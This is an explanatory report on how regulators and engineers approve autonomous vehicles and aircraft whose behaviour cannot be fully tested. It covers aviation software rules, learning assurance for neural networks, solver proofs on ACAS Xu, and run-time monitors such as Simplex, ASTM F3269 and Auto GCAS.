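# Certifying autonomous systems whose behaviour cannot be fully listed: assurance arguments and their weak points

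## Why an autonomous system's behaviour cannot be listed in advance

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have given it. Driverless cars are the best-known kind; others include pilotless aircraft, underwater vehicles and some weapons. Before such a machine goes into service, an authority must approve it, typically a vehicle regulator, an aviation agency or a defence ministry. For ordinary machines, engineers write down what the machine must do and in which conditions, then check that it does. With autonomous systems, the first step is already a problem, because no one can list all the situations the machine will meet or everything it will do in them.

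### The basic terms

A driverless van that delivers parcels in a mid-sized town is autonomous, while the conveyor that loads it is automated. The conveyor carries out a fixed set of actions with predetermined responses. The van can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment, which makes it autonomous under the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, an engineers' working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), say that people tell an autonomous system what to achieve and the system determines how. They argue that even a sophisticated robot on an assembly line is automated, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict its every decision.

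The van spots pedestrians with a neural network trained on labelled images. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. If the van also keeps learning on its rounds, so that its response to the same input changes over time, it is an adaptive system. A system with a learned component isn't always adaptive, because its developers can freeze the network after training.

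Verification and validation are the two kinds of checking. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, sums them up as two questions: "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Verification would establish that the van brakes within its specified distance. Validation would establish that it delivers parcels in a way its customers, and the people on its streets, find acceptable. Certification is a separate act, in which an approval authority formally acknowledges that the system meets specific requirements. Good test results are evidence for the people who must decide whether to accept the risk, but they are not certification.

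Every approval also assumes a setting. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the van, these might be town streets with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow. The intended envelope is the whole range of conditions and behaviour that the designer specified and the approval assumed. The actual envelope is what the van does and the conditions it meets, such as an unmapped street market or dirt on the camera. Accidents can happen where the actual envelope extends beyond the intended one.

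### How many cases there are

Suppose the van's engineers describe each street scene with 20 parameters, such as the van's speed, the distance to the next car, the height of the sun and the wetness of the road, and allow each parameter 10 values. That makes 10^20 scenes. A computer that simulated a million of them every second would need 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years, to simulate them all. Each additional parameter would multiply that time by 10.

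Ten values per parameter is a crude simplification. Researchers distinguish between a scenario described in plain words ("a cyclist overtakes the van at a junction"), a version with a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario with an exact value for each parameter. As *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes, a single set of ranges can yield infinitely many concrete scenarios, and earlier work found that an evenly spaced grid of test values can miss cases more critical than those on the grid.

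Engineers can use fewer parameters, but doing so loses information, and the choice of what to drop is a judgement that someone has to defend. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) cites UN Regulation 157, a vehicle rule that considers three types of scenario (a car cutting in, a car cutting out, and a car ahead braking) and gives no further explanation for its selection of parameters.

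A large random sample, the usual alternative to a full list, can measure average behaviour, much as a poll of a few thousand voters does for an election, but it can easily miss rare combinations. Suppose the van hits someone only when six of the 20 parameters each take one particular value: low sun, wet road, a small child, a lorry parked on the left, a certain speed and a smeared lens. If all values are equally likely, one random scene in a million contains that combination. After a million random scenes, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the testers have never seen it. The same is true of each of the roughly 39 billion six-way combinations. For any given combination of eight values, the chance of missing it is 99 per cent.

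An experiment on a commercial driving system shows the same thing in practice. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a lorry on a highway as a car cut in ahead of it, and added errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. They tried 2,000 random error patterns and found no collisions. The runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each, far slower than a million a second. They then used two programs that search for failures. One, trained by trial and error to cause crashes, produced a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs. The other, a generative model repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous patterns found so far, produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The team judged four of these physically unavoidable and five the planner's fault.

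The comparison slightly overstates the search programs' advantage, because each first had 1,000 training runs. The results also don't give a crash rate for real roads, because the errors came from an assumed worst-case sensor and the first program relied on very improbable patterns. The experiment does show that failures existed even though a random sample had found none. Such a sample can put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't identify the failures that remain. Targeted search is better at finding them, but only those caused by the kind of problem it is set up to look for, in this case errors in the position of one nearby vehicle.

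Collecting more driving data does not solve this problem either. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes both a "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of cases explodes, and a "curse of rarity", in which dangerous events are so uncommon that most data contain little information about them. According to *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), dangerous events make up an even smaller share of the data as scenarios gain dimensions. The same paper raises a more serious possibility, that the engineers' model omits the event that matters.

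### Four causes

Four obstacles prevent a complete list of an autonomous system's behaviour, and they need different remedies. A fast enough computer would overcome only one of them, the number of behaviours to list.

The van works in an open environment, among people and objects that its designers do not control. Leahy and colleagues write of "unknown unknowns", which arise when a system operates somewhere other than the place it was designed for, when the place changes, or when the system itself changes the place. For example, drivers who learn that the van always gives way may start to pull out in front of it, so that traffic no longer matches the original tests. Even in an example with just a few cars, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the possibilities grow factorially and that spelling them out is practically impossible. The paper offers a partial solution,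 which is to treat each car as a separate process and use a formal rule that implies all the ways their actions can interleave. A short description can then cover an enormous set of cases, but testers still have to run them one at a time, and the description covers only the kinds of road user that somebody thought to include.

Developers cannot fully specify some of the tasks an autonomous system must perform, such as recognising a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle presumably counts as one, and so does a child in a dinosaur costume, but no engineer can turn the full concept into a checkable statement about pixels. Developers instead supply thousands of labelled pictures, which, according to Dstl, express the requirement only partially. The difficulty also affects rules for the whole system. Leahy and colleagues show that the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away"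 spans three problems (what the sensors register, what the software decides, and what the brakes do), each with its own vocabulary. Engineers may be able to verify each one and still fail to connect them.

Rules for the whole vehicle tend to be even vaguer. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules on automated driving require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. The corresponding draft regulation is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. Most people can recognise competent driving, but a computer marking a million simulated journeys needs an exact criterion, and many scenes have no single correct action to compare against. Even with unlimited simulation, someone would still have to decide which results were passes.

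**Non-deterministic responses.** A non-deterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs, because of its internal workings or random outside influences. The safety engineer Chizek warns in *Autonomous System V&V* that passing a test once therefore guarantees little about the next attempt. If the van yields correctly in 99 out of 100 repeats of the same scene, a set of ten repeats will show no failures about 90 per cent of the time. Each of the 10^20 scenes therefore needs many runs. Non-determinism is distinct from complexity, and the Department of Defense strategy lists the two as alternatives. A system can respond identically every time and still be too complex for anyone to predict what it will do.

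**Updates.** Test results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Even moving a trained network from the developer's machines to the van's smaller computer may change its behaviour, because the smaller computer may store numbers less precisely. Retraining is a bigger problem, because a fix for cyclists may alter the response to pedestrians, and engineers cannot trace the effect line by line as they could in hand-written code. An adaptive van would also change between updates. Leahy and colleagues consider a system that monitors how far its own changes have weakened its verification and reruns the tests itself, but they concede that someone would then have to verify the part that does the re-verification.

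### "Certifiable trust"

The best-known official statement of the problem is in *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study by the US Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, of the research the service would need over the following two decades. The conclusions were Dahm's own and not official policy. He mainly argued that far greater use of autonomy could bring large gains in capability and savings in manpower, and that methods already existed to take autonomy well beyond the levels then in use. But the Air Force lacked a way to establish "certifiable trust" in what he called near-infinite state systems, machines with so many possible input states that testers could try only an insignificantly small fraction of them. He wrote that these systems were "inherently unverifiable" by the methods of the day, so no authority could certify them except for comparatively trivial uses. He called this the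 "single greatest technical barrier" to the benefits of autonomy in the near to middle term, and thought a solution might take a decade or more.

Dahm also worried that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without any certification and gain an advantage that the United States had denied itself. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons*, he observed that American regulators would not let the service fly highly adaptable systems without proof that they "will function as they are supposed to".

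Five years later, the Department of Defense strategy repeated this diagnosis and called the testing of all possible states "an unachievable goal". It also cited a finding by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because of the pressing demands of recent wars. The missing methods had blocked certification, but some autonomous technology was used without it.

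Dahm's framing has critics inside the same department. The 2015 working group pointed out that alarm at untested behaviour rests on a mistaken belief that today's software is exhaustively tested, when confidence in it comes from a series of quality steps and checklists. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification* goes further and suggests that hidden assumptions may cause more trouble than incomplete test coverage. This seems broadly right, since a team could simulate a billion street scenes in which every pedestrian stands upright and still not learn how the system would respond to a man kneeling to tie his shoelace.

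The phrase "certifiable trust" also conflates trust with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude. The 2015 strategy describes it as a status the system has in people's minds, which depends on what they have perceived and experienced, and notes that it "is not a trait of the system". Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, which Dstl describes as being worthy of trust. People on the van's route who have watched it stop for a month will probably trust it, though a month of ordinary crossings is almost no evidence of how it will handle low sun, a wet road and a smeared lens. Their neighbours may distrust a van with an excellent safety case. Excessive trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one idle. A certificate can attest only to trustworthiness, and only to the extent that the evidence supports it.

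Because a complete list of behaviours is out of reach, the people who approve autonomous systems need another basis for their decision, and they disagree about what it should be. Some rely on design rules and, where possible, mathematical proof to keep faults out from the start. Others accept a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, provided a simple, verified monitor can hand control to a safe backup. A third group asks the developer for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property, such as safety, in a stated setting. Others would base the decision on measured miles, hours and crashes. Some regulators prefer to approve provisionally and keep collecting safety data once the system is in service. Armed forces combine testing with review by senior officials, and leave part of the judgement to commanders. Some critics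 hold that no evidence now available is good enough for certain systems, and that approval should therefore be refused.

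## Approval through design rules and proof

Civil aviation regulators have decades of experience approving software that can kill people if it fails. They rely more on how developers built the software than on watching it perform. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Advocates of this approach want the same tracing, or a mathematical proof, for autonomous systems before they enter service.

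The best argument for the chain is that testing alone cannot replace it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate how much testing would be needed. A catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type, a rate of about one per billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for a given time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is about even. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and still more than a century with a thousand copies running side by side.

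Suppose the way engineers built the system gives them 95 per cent confidence that it contains no dangerous faults. Each failure-free hour of testing then supports a prediction of about ten hours of safe operation. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of such testing are enough, and that year's record helps to justify the next. The argument depends mostly on the prior confidence, which in turn depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the critical parts behave.

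### From requirement to code to test

The rules for this chain are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that aircraft software meets their regulations. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft assigns each piece of software a design assurance level, from A to E, based on the harm its failure could do. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet (71 at level A, 26 at level D, none at level E) and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

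| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

An airliner's ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to destroy lift. If they rose in flight the aircraft could crash, so a system requirement allows them to rise only on the ground. Engineers turn this into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into code. They record the links between these stages so that reviewers can follow them forward to confirm that every requirement was implemented and tested, and backward from the code to catch functions that no requirement calls for.

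Coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Suppose the spoilers may rise only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels carry weight or the wheels are spinning. This rule is one decision with three conditions. Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once, which test 1 below achieves. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve together. But both tests would still pass if a fault made the wheel-spin signal always read "no". Modified condition/decision coverage addresses this by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

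| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheel spin. These four tests, out of eight possible combinations, are enough to check the effect of each condition separately. With ten conditions, the minimum is typically 11 tests out of 1,024 combinations.

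Even this does not prove that the code is right. If a programmer mistakenly wrote "exactly one of weight and spin", the code would still pass all four tests, because the mistake only shows when all three conditions are true, and no test covers that case. Engineers can also follow the chain correctly and still build a bad requirement into the aircraft, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software behaved as specified in two fatal crashes. Still, each link in the chain produces something that a second engineer can inspect and dispute.

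### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a developer wants a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. A training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its answers match the labels on a set of images. Nobody writes low-level requirements for the network. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the result as broken links. The designer can't derive requirements that directly describe the network, and so can't show that they together meet the requirement above them. In effect, the trained weights are the low-level requirements, but an engineer can't say which requirement any one weight serves, so the backward links are broken too.

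Code coverage fails more completely. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network. This is because the code is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, commonly replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats this for each unit in the network. One image sends the program round the loop thousands of times, with positive and negative totals, so every line runs and every decision goes both ways. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would typically leave coverage at 100 per cent, even though the network could no longer find a runway.

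Safety engineers also list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects, but the FAA concedes that for a learned component the anomalous behaviour may not be "even identifiable". Engineers can still apply DO-178C to the loop that applies the weights and show that it computes exactly what they specify. Although Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, no human has written down a reason for the response.

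### Learning assurance

EASA has responded by moving the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's view that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". EASA's method, called learning assurance, covers all the planned work by which a developer shows that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the component meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and performs well on new data.

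Developers of conventional software follow a V-shaped process, working down one side from requirements to code and up the other from small tests to tests of the whole system. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft, sets out a W-shaped process for machine learning. For the runway network, the process would go roughly as follows.

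1. The developer states what the network must do and in which conditions, such as runway types, distances, weather and light.
2. The developer sets data requirements, then collects and labels images that cover those conditions, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. The developer chooses the type of network and the training method, trains the network and checks the result.
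4. The developer converts the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer, then tests the converted version.
5. The developer verifies the data and the learning independently, and checks the results against the requirements for the network and then for the larger system.

At the middle of the W-shaped process, training ends and developers begin converting the network to run on the aircraft's smaller computer. Under EASA's guidance, they must document every change made in the conversion and show that none degrades the network's behaviour.

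Generalisation is the hardest step. EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its developers' data. Suppose the runway network makes no mistakes on 100,000 test images, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet. The developers can then be 99 per cent confident that its error rate is below about one image in 22,000. A camera that takes ten images a second takes that many in under 40 minutes. Most single errors do no harm, because the next image corrects them, but errors with a common cause, such as low sun on wet tarmac, come in long runs. The error-rate limit also doesn't apply to conditions that the test images left out.

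This is far from one failure in a billion hours. Conventional software is similarly short of test hours, but its developers can add prior confidence from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may not be possible for systems with learned components. Learning assurance is a serious attempt to build such confidence by other means, and it would catch many ordinary mistakes, such as a training set with no night landings. But software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors has flown safely for decades, and no comparable record yet shows how often a network that completes the W-shaped process is free of dangerous faults.

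### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's limits on learned components reflect this doubt. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept these components only at level C or below, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before the aircraft flies. That excludes any component whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and any that learns in flight.

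EASA's rules are still proposals. The first formal proposal, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), sets general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would fit the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

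The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Autonomous aircraft mostly fall into a higher category, which EASA calls Level 3 or advanced automation. In June EASA (2026) published draft guidance that explores Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human user present, and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but it is a concept paper and is not binding.

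The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which is adaptive and which the roadmap treats as a research topic. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they only require that equipment perform its intended function and that failures stay within acceptable limits, but it does not think the existing software guidance is adequate. The AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, also wants regulators to build on existing frameworks, and to apply the same safety requirements to a function whatever technology performs it.

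Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the FAA's early cases, a Collins Aerospace program that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its regulations. The case shows that a neural network can fit the existing process, but it was an easy one because the pilot can ignore the advice and the function is level D, for which DO-178C requires no code coverage.

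A common standard would spare manufacturers two separate approvals. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main product is a draft standard called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened the draft for consultation in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and supporting documents due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

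They also report that the FAA worries the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to measure, for example, the network's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This worry seems justified, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and a reviewer can't check a network by reading its weights the way they could read code.

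A large autonomous passenger aircraft that depends on learned components therefore has no agreed route to approval. Small drones may be easier to approve, because the FAA suggests that level D could be enough for some of their systems, even where a failure could cause loss of control.

### What a solver can prove

Unlike code coverage or a test set, formal verification can provide a mathematical proof about every input in a region, including those nobody tried. The engineer supplies the network, an input region (a range for each input) and a property that the output must have. A program called a solver then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineer can study that failure. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

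For example, a toy network might take the speeds of two vehicles, x and y, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y and replaces a negative result with zero. Another does the same for y − x. The output is their sum, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. A quick solver might bound each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so this shows only that the sum is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. A better solver splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the second unit is zero and the output is x − y, which cannot exceed 1. If y is larger, the first unit is zero and the output is y − x, which also cannot exceed 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the property is proved.

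The number of cases makes proof difficult. Each unit is either active or at zero, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers handle this by ruling out most patterns in bulk and splitting into separate cases only where the quick bounds fail.

The field's standard example uses networks of that size and comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers computed the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in under three megabytes. Each network had 300 units and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

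In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires the network to advise a strong right turn when the other aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The speeds of both aircraft may vary widely. Reluplex proved that the network they checked meets this requirement for every combination of values in those ranges. For some other properties it found inputs on which a network broke the rule, and a few checks ran out of time.

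Solvers have improved greatly since then. Competitors in VNN-COMP, an annual solver competition, have proved some properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. VGG-16 is among the largest networks in the competition's benchmarks up to 2025. But comparing the number of weights overstates the progress, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole families of encounters, while each VGG-16 proof covers only tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph and doesn't extend to other photographs.

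### When nobody can state the property

A proof covers only the stated property over the stated inputs. The right-turn property is useful, but ten properties of that kind don't prove that the aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on the sensors, how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other pilot does. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers often have to verify a model of a system because the system itself is too complex. Solvers, for instance, commonly treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the onboard computer rounds its numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can fail in flight.

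For perception the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can give the solver the set of images containing one as its input region. The usual substitute is a proof that the network's answer for one labelled photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by a small amount. This rules out some failures from sensor noise. But when a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the permitted amount, so the proof does not cover the new image.

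Decisions are no easier, since competent driving has no exact definition either. A solver cannot check even a precise target, such as Leahy and colleagues' example of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight, until engineers break it down into requirements for the sensors, the planner and the brakes.

Defenders of the aviation approach can accept all of this and still argue that, where lives are at stake, developers should use learned components only for functions they can specify. In three real examples, learning makes a known function smaller or faster. The ACAS Xu networks approximate a table, so engineers can look up the correct answers. The Collins network replaces a conventional algorithm, which can supply correct answers for comparison. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace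 Center, applies EASA's approach to another collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and describes its operating conditions in finer detail than earlier work on the same task.

The reply is consistent, and for a flight-control function at level A it is probably right. But it rules out much of what makes machine learning attractive. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that aviation is turning to machine learning for problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. The delivery van can't operate without perception. Its developers could still prove properties of the planner and the brakes, but those proofs would depend on the van having detected the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby, who share aviation's standards, would therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and guard them with simpler, verified ones.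 They admit, however, that a guard for a driverless car may itself need a neural network to perceive the road.

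## Approval through a simple monitor around a complex controller

Many control engineers would base approval mainly on a simple monitor. In their view, nobody has to certify the complex controller if a small, verified part of the system can always take over in time. For example, a neural network might fly a cargo drone while a short conventional program compares the drone's path with the terrain and pulls it up when necessary. The regulator would examine the short program. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the checking continues while the machine is running. The Department of Defense has named it a possible alternative to exhaustive testing.

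*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify, and that developers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is part of the approach's appeal, and it would matter a lot to a company that retrains its van's network every month.

### The Simplex architecture

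The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, credit the term to Seto and colleagues in 1998 and the description "using simplicity to control complexity" to Sha in 2001. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure would have been too dangerous to risk. The system repeats four steps many times a second.

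1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller, a simple program with one or a few safe manoeuvres, could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command on. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the backup controller.

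If the machine starts in a state from which the backup works, each round either leads to another such state or starts the backup while it still works. The machine therefore stays safe however bad the proposed commands are. This argument holds for any complex controller, whether it is a neural network, a human pilot or an attacker. It relies on the monitor having an accurate reading of the machine's current state and being able to predict the next one.

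### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet, although no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its backup controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. It then needs 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop, for a total of 30 m. In general, for speed v, delay t and deceleration b, a state is recoverable if the gap is at least vt + v²/(2b).

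The monitor must therefore act with some margin before the gap falls to 30 m. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 m between checks. If the distance reading can also be wrong by 2 m, the monitor must brake when the measured gap is about 33.5 m.

A formula can describe the recoverable set for a car driving in a straight line, but for an aircraft over mountains the set is usually too complicated to write down. The monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they run.

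### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM turned this design into a procedure for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), covers any "complex function" that developers did not build to aviation's usual rules, including neural networks and parts bought from the car industry.

The designer places a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions (the backup controllers) and an input manager around this function. The input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use it. For instance, it would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees. The designer also sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit at which the monitor acts. In the braking example, the outer limit is contact with the lorry and the inner limit is 33.5 m. To set the inner limit,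 the designer must add up every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and keep false alarms to an acceptable rate.

F3269 also defines where the protection applies, which it calls coverage:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_M is the set of operating points at which at least one monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour, and D_RF is the set at which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Operators may use the system only where the two sets overlap. If a drone's terrain monitor works up to 40 m/s and its pull-up manoeuvre works only above 15 m/s, the complex controller may fly the drone only between those speeds.

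Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the guard must meet the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed, so a guard around a level A function must itself be level A. To see why, suppose a network issues a catastrophic command once in 1,000 hours. To keep catastrophes to one in a billion hours, the guard may fail to stop only one in a million such commands. If the network issued one every hour, the guard could miss only one in a billion. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the main controller.

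### A guard around a human pilot

The best evidence for the method comes from a system in which the complex controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, typically because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

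Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard (at 5 g in an F-16). It compares that path, plus a buffer, with a stored terrain map. If they meet, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

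The system's designers made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions only their third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection.

Engineers defined a nuisance activation using a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. The rule uses the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, the engineers don't count it as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose smaller buffers for low flying and accept less protection.

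Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count of rescues, at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes and that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel would soon fit it to its F-16s.

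These rescues are convincing evidence that a simple guard can work, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without one. But the problem suits the method unusually well, since the ground doesn't move and is already mapped, and the same manoeuvre works almost every time.

### Learned controllers in flight

There is less evidence for guards around learned flight controllers. Appendices to F3269 give designers examples of a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an uncrewed aircraft's flight controls. The most relevant recent flight test used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing autonomy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that its Guardrails system passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the safety limits.

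Guardrails adjusts commands gradually, whereas a Simplex switch replaces them all at once. It uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and falls to zero at the limit. The filter restricts how fast this number may fall, and the restriction tightens near the limit. As a simplified example, the number could be the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, which the filter might allow to fall by at most a tenth per second. The aircraft could then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at no more than 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. Adjusting commands gradually avoids the sudden jolts and rapid back-and-forth switching that a simple switch can cause.

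The pilot in these tests was human. That could matter in practice, even though the safety argument makes no assumption about who gives the commands. A network could issue a pattern of commands that no test pilot would think of, such as rapid reversals that push the aircraft beyond what the filter's model can predict.

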